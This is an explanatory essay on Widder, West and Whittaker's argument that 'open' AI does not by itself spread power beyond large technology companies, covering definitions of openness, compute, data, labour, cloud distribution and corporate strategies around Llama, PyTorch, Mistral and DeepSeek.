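# Widder, West and Whittaker's critique of 'open' AI and Big Tech power

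## The two papers and what they mean by 'open' AI

Some companies that develop AI models keep them on their own servers and sell access. Others publish files that anyone can download, run and change. Supporters often argue that publishing these files spreads control over AI beyond the largest technology companies. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) disputed that argument in *Open (For Business)*. David Gray Widder was then at Carnegie Mellon University, Meredith Whittaker at the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the messaging app Signal, and Sarah Myers West at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies AI and corporate power. In November 2024, the journal *Nature* published a reworked version titled *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*.

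Widder, West and Whittaker wrote the first version while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Companies and trade groups were pressing legislators to exempt open-source AI from much of it, arguing that open models give newcomers a chance. The three say they wrote the paper because the most strident calls came from many of the firms that open models were supposed to challenge.

A few technical terms recur in the dispute. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a long calculation that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights until the predictions improve. A user can then run the model with the finished weights, without seeing the training data. Running a trained model to produce answers is called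 inference. A base model is a large model that a developer trains from scratch. Others can adapt it to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and the training code.

Widder, West and Whittaker keep quotation marks around 'open' because developers use the word so loosely. They use 'open' AI for any system that offers at least one component for inspection, reuse or further development. They deliberately include "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest claims" because they wanted to study how the word influences legislators and the public, and weak claims have influence too. Because the category is so wide, a finding about one system need not hold for another. For example, criticism of secrecy about training data is fair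 for Meta's Llama models but does not apply to Pythia, a family of models that the nonprofit EleutherAI released with its training data.

### The argument in four steps

Both papers make the same case, which breaks down into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Openness in AI can offer transparency, reusability and extensibility, each of them in degrees.
2. The resources for building large models and deploying them at scale stay concentrated in a few large companies, even when the models themselves are public.
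3. Large companies profit from openness, and they invoke it when they lobby.
4. Openness alone therefore does not spread power over AI, and relying on it may make matters worse.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that openness alone does not spread power, because a release that leaves out what a competitor needs most will create few competitors by itself. The bolder claim, that relying on openness may make matters worse, also needs premise 3, so a reader can accept the first claim and doubt the second. The authors present the bolder claim as a possibility, writing that hopes pinned on open-source AI in isolation "could make things far worse".

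### Transparency, reusability and extensibility

In the 2023 paper, transparency is the ability to access and check a system's source code, documentation and data. Reusability means that third parties are able and legally permitted to reuse the code or data. Extensibility is the ability to build on a finished model, usually by fine-tuning it. The authors acknowledge that this scheme mixes ideas from open-source software and open science. They also draw on the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman, who in 2023 described AI release as a gradient with many steps between fully closed and fully open.

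Systems with the same label can be far apart on that gradient. Meta called its 2023 model, Llama 2, open source. Anyone could download the weights, but Meta disclosed little about the training data and wrote its own licence. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not recognise that licence. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo with its weights, a detailed account of its training and configuration, and the long-established MIT licence, which permits almost any use. It trained the model on the Pile, a public collection that it compiled from 22 smaller datasets. The *Nature* article makes the same contrast between two newer models, Llama 3 and Pythia. Pythia is its example of a maximally open system, with weights, code, training data and documentation all available under a permissive licence.

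Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, and an acceptable use policy prohibits a list of applications. In the law review article *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (an engineer and two law professors) treat both as limits that a genuinely open model would not have. The user threshold affects only a handful of very large companies, while the use policy and the missing training data affect everyone.

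Critics use the term "openwashing" for calling a system open when the access or rights it gives do not justify the label. Judging whether a label is justified requires a standard, and as Widder and colleagues remarked, there was no agreed standard for AI in 2023. The Open Source Initiative proposed one in 2024, under which an AI system is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

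Volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition on existing models. According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, Pythia passed and Llama 2 did not, though the organisation stresses that these results are not certifications. The definition lets developers withhold data that they cannot legally share, such as medical records, because the organisation wants open-source AI to exist in fields like health care. Maximal openness is stricter because it includes the training data itself.

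Large companies' open models generally resemble Llama more than Pythia. Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten leading models released in 2024 and 2025 and found public weights for six of them. Four of the six, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Nvidia and xAI, had permissive licences, so the complaint about Llama's terms does not apply to open-weight models in general. The complaint about transparency still applies, because five of the six developers kept both their training data and their training code private. Only Nvidia published its training code and part of its data.

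### Limits that hold even for maximally open systems

Widder and colleagues describe a limit on each property that remains even when a developer publishes everything. The limit on reusability is cost. Anyone who reuses a large model under a free licence must still pay for the computers that serve it to the public, so the right to reuse it is worth most to those who can afford to run it.

Extensibility is limited because fine-tuning starts after the developer of the base model has made what the authors call its 'editorial' decisions, such as the choice of training data, and the fine-tuned model inherits them. They compare fine-tuned products to "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The image is harsher than their point, since they accept that building on ready-made models has value. A clinic that fine-tunes Llama on its own records may get just the tool it wants, but it has no say in how Meta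 builds the next Llama.

The way models work also limits transparency. In ordinary software, programmers write down what the program should do, and a reader can follow the instructions from a given input to its result. The code of a language model sets out only the form of the calculation, which is the same for a question about cooking as for one about explosives. How the model handles each question depends on its weights, which nobody wrote by hand or labelled with a meaning. Someone with every file can run the model and observe its answers, but cannot tell from reading the files how it will behave in an untested setting. Even the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open source software, describes the behaviour of modern AI systems as often unpredictable and inexplicable.

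Companies usually add standing instructions, content filters and connections to other software when they build a model into a commercial product. Nobel and colleagues point out that these additions can make two products behave very differently even when both run on the same weights. An outsider who has studied the published model may therefore still be unable to predict how the product will behave.

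This limit on transparency applies at least as much to closed models, whose internals outsiders cannot examine at all. A researcher who downloads a model's weights can test a fixed copy as often as she likes, without asking the company or wondering whether it has changed the model. The limit therefore weakens the claim that reading the published material will reveal what a system does, but it does not weaken the case for testing.

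Open code still needs someone to test it. Widder and colleagues cite the Heartbleed bug to counter the long-held view among open-source advocates that many eyes on public code will find its faults. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic, and it let attackers extract passwords and other private information. Anyone could have inspected the code, and about two-thirds of the world's websites relied on it, but the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Widder and colleagues attribute the flaw's late discovery partly to this lack of money for audits. After the flaw became public in 2014, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others set up a fund to maintain the code, each contributing $300,000.

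A single case is enough to refute the idea that access guarantees scrutiny, which is all Widder, West and Whittaker's argument requires. It doesn't show how often open code goes unexamined, or whether closed code fares better. They expect the problem to be worse in AI, because an audit has to examine a model's effects where people use it, and that takes far more time and access than reading code. They add that anyone who argues that open AI will be safer should say who will carry out the audits and who is responsible for flaws that nobody fixes.

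### What the authors concede

Neither paper argues against openness. The 2023 text takes no position on whether openness in AI is good or bad in general, and it credits the more open systems with letting researchers and developers outside the large companies examine and build on models they could never have trained themselves. These systems also allow some kinds of auditing that would not otherwise happen, and public datasets help outsiders assess how a model acquired its faults.

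Widder, West and Whittaker do not see closed AI as the solution either. They take seriously the worry that criminals could fine-tune a public model, but ask why an equally powerful model rented through a cloud contract with Microsoft or Google should be less dangerous. They think closed datasets mostly worsen the consent and copyright problems that open ones raise.

Widder, West and Whittaker argue that maximally open AI is necessary for democratised AI but not sufficient. Sharing control over AI among many people would require systems like Pythia, but such systems could also exist while a few companies held most of the power. They are therefore criticising the belief that openness is enough. In a footnote, they add that more than one of them doubts AI can ever be democratised.

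### From the 2023 paper to the *Nature* article

Widder and colleagues posted the 2023 paper on the research repository SSRN, where it is now listed as accepted by *Nature*, so the *Nature* article is a later version of the same work. The 2023 paper is longer and more polemical, and it includes replies to particular opponents. One section covers OpenAI as an example of openness used for marketing, and another covers four claims in the policy debate: that open AI brings safety through transparency, that it creates insecurity, that it reduces concentration and that it drives innovation.

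*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, the *Nature* article, is shorter than the 2023 paper and focuses more closely on the components of AI systems: models, data, labour, development frameworks (shared software toolkits for building models) and computing power. It is also more specific about remedies. The 2023 paper discusses in broad terms checking the power of large technology companies and building alternatives to their infrastructure, while the *Nature* article names antitrust enforcement and data privacy protections as measures needed alongside openness. This makes its argument easier to test, because one can compare what openness achieves with and without those measures.

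### Whether 'closed' is the right word

The title of the *Nature* article fits its text badly. If openness is a gradient, 'open' systems cannot all be 'actually closed', and the authors themselves describe Pythia as about as open as AI gets. The abstract of the 2023 paper suggests what they mean, since it uses 'closed' to describe the resources for building AI from scratch and deploying it at scale, which remain out of reach for almost everyone. A model can therefore be open in what it gives a downloader and still be 'closed' in the title's sense, because the downloader lacks those resources. But a legislator who reads only the title could easily conclude that it makes no difference whether a company publishes its training data, though the authors believe that it does.

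Nobel and colleagues want to abandon the distinction between open and closed AI. They argue that lawmakers inherited it from software, where openness depended mostly on access to one component, the source code. They cite the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which equates 'open source' with 'open weight'. They propose "differential openness" instead, dividing an AI system into eight components, each with its own scale of openness: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives its model), operational controls and records, the application through which people use the model, and human labour. They think policymakers should ask which components matter for their purpose, because publishing weights, for example, can help innovation but also help an adversary.

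This proposal conflicts with the title of the *Nature* article but hardly with its contents. In their law review article, Nobel and colleagues list it among earlier works that recognise openness as many-sided, and cite it for the claim that a few powerful companies control the components. Widder and colleagues ask how openness affects the power of large companies, whereas Nobel and colleagues assess it against several goals, including national security, and treat it as a tool whose worth depends on the circumstances. They also count computing hardware as a component of the AI system that can itself be more or less open. Still, on both accounts, a model like Llama or Pythia is constrained if it can run only on a few companies' proprietary clusters of chips, however freely its weights circulate.

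## Compute, data, labour and customers: what released weights do not supply

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the product of an expensive training run for free. Widder, West and Whittaker's second premise is that a would-be rival to the large AI companies also needs computing power (compute), prepared training data, workers and a way to reach customers. Their case is stronger for some of these than for others, and parts of it have become dated since 2023.

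### The cost of training and the cost of use

A developer pays to train a model before it brings in any revenue, and pays for inference every time someone uses it. Widder and colleagues argued in 2023 that inference could cost far more than training, though companies kept the figures in confidential contracts and public evidence was thin. They cited what they called an "armchair estimate" that running ChatGPT for a week took more compute than training GPT-4, the model behind it.

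The *Nature* article could draw on measurements, though for a far smaller model called BLOOMz-7B. They come from Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023), in *Power Hungry Processing*, who obtained the energy for training (51,686 kilowatt-hours) and fine-tuning (7,571) from the developers' records. They measured the energy of an average use themselves, at 0.0001 kilowatt-hours. The point at which use overtakes training and fine-tuning together is then:

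(51,686 + 7,571) ÷ 0.0001 = 592,570,000 uses

One person asking a hundred questions a day would use less than four kilowatt-hours a year, and would need more than 16,000 years to match the energy used to train the model. A service with ten million users, each asking ten questions a day, would match it in six days. A chatbot built on the same model would probably match it sooner, because longer answers take more energy and BLOOMz-7B's answers in the tests averaged fewer than 12 tokens (words or parts of words).

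The burden of inference therefore falls on companies that serve the public, and hardly at all on a researcher or a small clinic. Large companies already faced it well before ChatGPT. According to *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024), inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Meta devoted 70% of its AI infrastructure's power capacity to it. Inference is now the dominant workload across AI, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026).

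However, a large inference bill does not by itself keep newcomers out. The bill grows with the number of customers, who can pay for it, whereas a company must pay for training before it has any customers. Inference favours large companies only if chips are scarce or if each answer costs a small provider more. Widder and colleagues thought both were true. As evidence of scarcity, they quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told Congress in 2023 that his company was very short of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. On cost, they pointed to the efficiencies of centralised computing. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and a busy server can use each reading for many users' questions, so each answer costs less than on a server with a single user.

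### Who makes the chips and who owns them

The *Nature* article put Nvidia's share of the market for advanced AI chips at between 70% and 90%. That share has changed little since. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, reported industry estimates of around 80% for high-end data-centre chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives Nvidia only about three-fifths of AI computing power, probably because that measure includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. In China, however, where US export controls keep out Nvidia's most advanced chips, Huawei has nearly caught up, according to market research for the first half of 2026 in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

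Part of Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, its proprietary software toolkit for programming its chips, which spares developers from writing complex functions from scratch. A company that builds on CUDA has to rework its code before it can switch to another maker's chips, even if they are cheaper or faster. Nvidia calls the confidence that CUDA gives customers one of its deepest "moats". The *Nature* article gives a figure of over four million CUDA developers. Nvidia's annual filing for fiscal 2026 gives 7.5 million, but that figure includes people who use its other software tools, and Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026) still gives four million, so the difference does not show growth.

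Widder and colleagues also noted that an open alternative can still depend on the same hardware. OpenAI released Triton, a programming language for AI chips, as open-source software, but in 2023 it ran only on Nvidia's GPUs. Triton has since gained support for AMD's chips, so this example no longer holds.

Who owns AI chips matters at least as much to the distribution of power over AI as who makes them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data miss some owners, so the true share may be lower if the missing ones are mostly small. Epoch AI also found that Google held the most compute, mainly on chips it designed itself. So if Google's chips displaced Nvidia's, Nvidia would lose power, but the five companies as a group would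 not.

Governments own some compute too. BigScience, a research collaboration, trained its BLOOM model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Widder and colleagues call this the rare exception to dependence on large companies' clouds. Singapore's newest national research supercomputer has more than 1,500 Nvidia GPUs, Koh reported, and the country's national facility serves over 9,000 public researchers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips into one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is about a hundred times as many chips as the Singapore machine has, a gap that differences between the chips are unlikely to close.

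### DeepSeek's six-million-dollar model

DeepSeek is also the best-known example cited against the claim that only a few giant companies can afford to train large models. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which many people took to be the price of catching up with American companies. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

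The report says that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs years earlier. A newcomer with six million dollars could therefore pay for the final training run only if someone else had already done the research and experiments needed to design it.

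Still, the objection is a serious one. DeepSeek was not one of the companies Widder and colleagues had in mind, and it trained a leading model with about 2,000 GPUs when American companies were buying them by the hundred thousand. It also published the weights and described its methods in detail, so others could skip some of the research whose cost the $5.576 million figure excludes. A well-funded outsider now looks able to afford the cost of training, but very few outsiders have the backing of a hedge fund, as DeepSeek did.

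Inference has become cheaper as well. Nvidia's annual review cites measurements in which its newer systems produced tokens at up to 35 times lower cost than the previous generation. Total demand has still grown, because models that reason step by step generate many more tokens before they answer. The 35-fold saving also requires a system that links 72 GPUs in a single rack. A small company can lower its costs by renting time on one, but it still depends on the system's owner.

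### Models on personal machines

People who can run models on their own computers don't need to rent computing power. Widder and colleagues argued in a 2023 footnote that such models had limited, small-scale uses and that centralised computing was more efficient. They mentioned Alpaca, a Stanford model known for running on a laptop, whose makers took down their public chatbot because of its cost and false answers. But that example concerns a public service, and someone running Alpaca at home did not have to pay to host one.

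Local use has since become much more practical, largely through llama.cpp, a free program that the developer Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023. Meta had written the software for its first LLaMA model for expensive Nvidia GPUs. Gerganov made the model run on ordinary processors by storing each weight in fewer bits. Using four bits per weight instead of 16 makes the weights less precise, but it reduces the memory needed for a model with seven billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, which fits on a normal laptop.

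Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, asked who controls this software. Widder is also an author of the two papers on 'open' AI, so the study extends his argument rather than testing it independently. The three collected all 7,681 code contributions the project's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the contributions by the files they changed and traced contributors' employers through email addresses, profiles and membership of the project's organisation. They then read company statements, blogs and project discussions to work out why each company took part.

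Individuals made about 65% of the accepted contributions in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026, with companies and the project's core team making up the difference. The number of contributions from individuals may still have held steady or even risen. The core team here includes anyone in the project's organisation, so some of the shift may be volunteers becoming maintainers, as happens when a healthy project grows.

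Contributors have adapted llama.cpp to 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from Apple, Intel and Huawei, which gives these companies a place in local AI that most of them lack in data centres. The code for Nvidia's chips has received the most contributions, roughly 800, but Nvidia's own engineers made only a small share of them. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads mostly added thin layers that translate Nvidia's CUDA commands for their own chips.

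Nvidia concentrated instead on Vulkan, a shared standard meant to work on any maker's GPU. By 2026 Nvidia made about half of the contributions to llama.cpp's Vulkan code. One contribution added a feature that works only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor promptly asked whether a version for all makers could follow. Lee and colleagues see this as steering open code towards one company's products. The episode shows that Nvidia can shape the shared code in its own favour, but not that owners of other chips ended up worse off.

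In February 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, hired Gerganov and his core team. Its staff had already built tools that convert models from the site into llama.cpp's format and download them directly. Hugging Face now employs the people who decide what goes into the program and runs the site where many users look for models to load into it. Lee and colleagues describe this as a new form of capture and attribute it partly to money, since the project's early investors had funded its start but not its permanent maintenance.

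"Capture" is a strong word for what they found. The code keeps its permissive licence, so others can copy it and continue developing it without Hugging Face if the company misuses its position. Hugging Face is not a Big Tech company, although Google, Amazon and Nvidia are among its investors, and it reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant backer. Accepted contributions measure engineering work but are a poor guide to how many people use a feature or who profits from it, and a one-line repair counts as much as a month's labour. Employers' names are often missing or out of date, and the data cover only one project, though an unusually important one.

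Lee and colleagues accept that running a model locally reduces dependence on cloud companies. This resolves most of the complaint about inference for a person or a small office, but it does not help a company that wants to serve millions of people. Every model that llama.cpp runs also still comes from a developer who could afford to train it.

### Data that is free but not ready

Widder and colleagues conclude that free training data still leaves a developer with a costly job of curation. Copying data costs little, and Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes a huge collection of web pages that it updates monthly. The Pile is also free to download. But raw web text is full of duplicates, spam and stray computer code, and a model trained on it without preparation performs worse. For BLOOM, the BigScience team combined 498 datasets, set up a process to govern their use, and filtered the material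 partly by hand. Meta mixed seven datasets in varying proportions for the first LLaMA.

Unlike compute, curated data can be used by everyone once somebody has produced it, which weakens this conclusion. Developers can now start from FineWeb, a filtered and deduplicated collection of about 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl that Hugging Face released in 2024. But public collections cannot replace material that companies license privately or gather from their own users. Developers have also been publishing less of their training data, which makes good curation harder to copy.

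Some communities have a different objection, that opening data may help the wrong people. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, holds recordings of the Māori language and has used them to build speech technology. It refuses to release the recordings as open source because many indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, while large companies have plenty. It wrote that by opening its data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Instead, it offers the data under its own Kaitiakitanga licence, which is named after a Māori principle of guardianship and leaves control with the people the data came from.

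This supports the premise, since free data is most useful to whoever has the compute to exploit it. Widder and colleagues cite Te Hiku with approval, but its terms rule out the permissively licensed training data that maximal openness requires. They do not explain how a model could be maximally open and still respect such terms.

### Human labour and its substitutes

Widder and colleagues list four kinds of work that large AI systems require:

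- labelling and classifying data
- calibrating models with human feedback
- moderating content and giving other support after release
- engineering, product development and maintenance

A newly trained base model continues text plausibly, but it may ramble or produce something vile. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers compare several of its answers and choose the best. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. Some workers also label violent or abusive text so that the system learns to avoid it. OpenAI hired people in Kenya to do this labelling through the outsourcing firm Sama, and Widder and colleagues describe low wages, repeated exposure to horrific material and no meaningful support.

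Widder, West and Whittaker argue that this work costs a lot in total, even when each worker earns little, so most newcomers cannot afford it. They also argue on moral grounds that a system that depends on badly paid people who have no say in it hardly deserves the word "democratic", however open its weights. Cheaper methods could undermine the first argument without affecting the moral one.

Such methods existed before the 2023 paper. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, though Anthropic still used human choices to make its model helpful. Alpaca's makers paid less than $500 for 52,000 training examples written by an OpenAI model. DeepSeek went further in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which learned to reason from automatic checks on its answers to mathematics and programming problems, without human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's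 answers were hard to read, and DeepSeek added curated examples before releasing the more polished R1.

The critique's premise about labour is weaker than it was, at least for tasks where a computer can check the answer. This is partly because of released weights, since a downloaded model can generate training examples and grade answers for its successor. A developer who uses a closed model for this may be restricted by its owner's terms. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models, while DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows it.

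The large companies still pay for human judgement. In June 2025 Meta spent about $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, one of the data-labelling firms that Widder and colleagues had named two years earlier. Meta also wanted the company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, so the price is a poor guide to the value of labelling alone. Automatic checks are less useful for legal advice or medical conversations, where it takes an expert to judge whether an answer is good. In those fields, the work seems to be moving from many low-paid workers to fewer, more expensive specialists, who may be no easier for a newcomer to afford.

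### Reaching customers through other companies' clouds

A company with a good model still has to sell it. Many businesses already keep their data and software in a cloud run by Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and adding an AI model to that contract is easier than dealing with a new supplier. The cloud company earns money from the computing whichever model the customer picks. Widder, West and Whittaker argue that even a successful rival therefore tends to reach customers through the cloud companies it hoped to challenge.

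Widder, West and Whittaker's *Nature* article uses Mistral as an example. The French company became known in 2023 for open-weight models under a permissive licence. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would supply computing power, invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models to customers of its Azure cloud. The deal centred on Mistral's new and best model, Mistral Large, which was not open-weight.

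The deal did not tie Mistral to Microsoft for long. Within months, Mistral Large was also available through Amazon's cloud. Mistral also sells access through its own platform and lets businesses install its models on their own servers. In June 2025 it announced its own cloud service, Mistral Compute, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems at a site in France. Three months later the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral.

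Mistral's history therefore counts against the strict version of the claim, that AI companies can reach the market only through the large clouds. But Mistral needed investors with billions of euros to build its own cloud, which runs on Nvidia's chips. EleutherAI, which publishes far more about its models than Mistral does, depends on donations and sponsors for its computing.

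## How large companies gain from openness

A company that spends millions of dollars training a model and then gives the weights away needs another way to benefit. Widder, West and Whittaker's third premise is that large companies have several such ways, and that they also invoke openness when they lobby for lighter regulation. Widder and colleagues base the claim about profit mainly on the history of open-source software, because technology companies learned to make money from free code long before ChatGPT.

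### IBM, Google and Amazon

Microsoft originally treated open source as an enemy, and in internal memos that leaked in 1998 its executives called it a "short-term revenue and platform threat". Around 2000, IBM committed $1 billion to Linux, a free operating system. IBM earned most of its money from computers and services, so it could afford to support free software that took customers from Microsoft's Windows and from proprietary Unix systems. But IBM was the challenger to Windows and never gained control of Linux, so its example shows that companies can profit from open projects, but not that openness protects a market leader.

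Google used Android to control a platform. It bought Android in 2005 and announced it as open source in 2007. Phone makers got a free operating system, developers wrote apps for it, and the apps attracted buyers. But Google kept its app store proprietary, and phone makers that wanted it had to accept conditions such as preinstalling Google's search app. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion over such restrictions. Widder and colleagues, drawing on a 2022 study by Britain's competition authority, conclude that the open licence encouraged competition among apps but did not make it easier to launch a rival operating system.

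In 2019 Amazon began selling DocumentDB, a cloud database that works with programs written for MongoDB, an open-source database that volunteers had helped to build and test. Widder and colleagues call DocumentDB a fork in one place, which would mean that Amazon copied MongoDB's code, and a re-implementation in another. The second term is more accurate, because Amazon wrote its own software to respond to MongoDB's commands. Amazon therefore profited more from MongoDB's design and popularity than from its contributors' code.

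Open-weight models are simpler to resell because a cloud company can run the downloaded weights unchanged and charge for the computing. Meta expected cloud companies to resell Llama. In July 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the large ones should share the revenue, and the user threshold in Llama's licence forces the biggest companies to negotiate with Meta.

### PyTorch and the people who run it

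The fourth precedent comes from AI itself. In 2017 Meta released PyTorch, a development framework of ready-made code for building and training models. Meta's own products run on it, so when a university researcher publishes a new method in PyTorch, Meta's engineers can adopt it with little rewriting. Zuckerberg gave investors much the same explanation in 2023. Google's rival framework, TensorFlow, released in 2015, works smoothly with the AI chips that Google rents out through its cloud, so the free framework leads developers towards a paid service. Students who learn either framework also learn to work in ways that suit the company behind it.

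This steering has limits. TensorFlow had a two-year start and Google's backing, yet by 2022 most academic AI papers used PyTorch, which Google's competitor Meta created. Soumith Chintala, who led PyTorch for almost eight years, put its adoption in AI at over 90% in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025). In slides for a 2026 talk, PyTorch presenters argued that a new chip has to work with PyTorch to matter for AI training, and named Google among the companies that take part for this reason.

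In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. According to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), the first board had representatives from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In September 2026 Alibaba's cloud division and the Chinese chip maker Cambricon joined as top-tier members, which gave each a board seat, as Futurum Group's *PyTorch Foundation Deepens Chinese AI Ecosystem Ties* (2026) reported.

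PyTorch's core maintainers, a small group of engineers, have the final say on technical decisions. They keep their positions when they change employers. When PyTorch announced that Alban Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki were joining the group, five of its seven members worked for Meta, including Desmaison. Chintala left Meta in November 2025. PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change* records the vote that made Desmaison his successor as lead, and PyTorch (2026) still listed Desmaison as lead in June.

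Meta has therefore given up formal control, though its engineers have had a large influence on the code. The companies that now share control are mostly very large too, so power has spread within the industry more than beyond it. Chintala thanked Zuckerberg for believing that open-sourcing was "a sound business strategy". He also described his old job as leading "the software layer that powers the entire AI industry", and said such power was hard to give up.

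### The LLaMA leak and free labour

Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. A week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and outsiders began fine-tuning the model. In a memo that leaked that spring, a Google engineer called Meta the "one clear winner", because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Outsiders were building on Meta's design, so Meta could put their improvements straight into its products. In July Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed commercial use. Widder and colleagues consider this a sensible business decision, because they see outside fine-tuning as free product development for the company that trained the base model.

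Meta did get some help of this kind. For example, the volunteers behind llama.cpp got its model running on ordinary laptops. But the memo was one engineer's view of a competitor, and it described what Meta could do with outside work, not how much it had used. Meta's rivals can also adopt any improvement that outsiders publish.

Meta's early lead did not keep outside developers with the company either. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), cite an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Published adaptations are a poor measure of revenue, but they are the kind of outside work that Meta was expected to collect, according to the memo.

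### When openness pays

Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to examine a different benefit, customer loyalty. A developer sells a customer access to its AI model, which the customer adapts into an application. In the second of two periods, a rival developer offers an equally capable AI model. The first developer chooses a high or low fee per use and a degree of openness, η, which covers anything that makes its AI model easier to adapt, from documentation to downloadable weights. The customer decides how much work to put into the application, which determines the application's quality, Q.

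Openness makes the customer's work cheaper, but it also helps the rival, because the customer can reuse published tools and configurations after switching. Experience favours the first developer. As people use the application, the customer's staff learn how to get the best from that developer's AI model, and in the basic version of the theory none of this knowledge carries over to the rival's. The cost of adaptation is:

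- in the first period: cQ² ÷ (1 + η)
- in the second period, if the customer stays: cQ² ÷ [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + m)]
- in the second period, if the customer switches: cQ² ÷ [(1 + η)(1 + m)]

Here c sets the general level of costs, Q₁ is the application's quality in the first period, and k is the strength of learning. Both developers choose the maximum openness, m, in the second period because they face no later competition. Both then charge the low fee, so the customer stays if kQ₁ ≥ η, meaning that its experience saves at least as much as the first developer's published material would save after a switch.

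The first developer's most profitable strategy depends on k. The table applies the formulas to an example from Xu and colleagues, with fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | First developer |
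| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | First developer |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer would cost the developer too much, so it opens fully to encourage use, charges the high fee while it can, and then lets the customer leave. When learning is stronger, the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. When learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee, and the customer gains so much experience from heavy use that the developer can be fairly open without losing the customer.

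A law requiring full openness can backfire in the last case. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge the low fee, and the higher fee can discourage use in the first period. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" if the loss exceeds the later gain from easier switching. With the values in the table, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range they study. When k is 0.25, the law still raises total welfare. The trap can also disappear if the customer can transfer some of its experience to the rival's AI model.

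These results come from assumptions about one customer and two developers, without market data. The theory also assumes that the developer sets the price of using its AI model. That assumption fits Alibaba, which releases Qwen models and sells hosted access to them, although other companies can also host open weights and may charge less. It fits Meta less well, because Meta gave Llama away without relying on hosting fees.

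Still, the theory separates profiting from openness and entrenching dominance, which Widder and colleagues tend to treat as the same thing. A developer following the first strategy in the table is as open as possible and makes the most profit it can, but loses its customer to a rival. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, likewise treats openness as a company strategy. He remains critical of the leading firms, but expects some knowledge to spill over to others as these firms compete for technological leadership.

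### Meta and OpenAI change course

In April 2026 Meta introduced a new model, Muse Spark, through its own apps and paid access for developers, but did not make the weights downloadable. This supports Widder, West and Whittaker's view that the company sets the terms. Developers who had built on Llama had no say in whether Meta's next model would be open, and could not train a successor themselves. They can keep the Llama weights they have already downloaded, since Meta cannot recall them.

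Muse Spark also counts against the stronger claim that openness entrenches dominance. Meta had three years of outside contributions, a widely known model and a framework that nearly everyone used. If these had secured its position, it would have had little reason to change its approach. The decision fits a more modest version of the premise, that a company releases weights for as long as it expects to gain from doing so.

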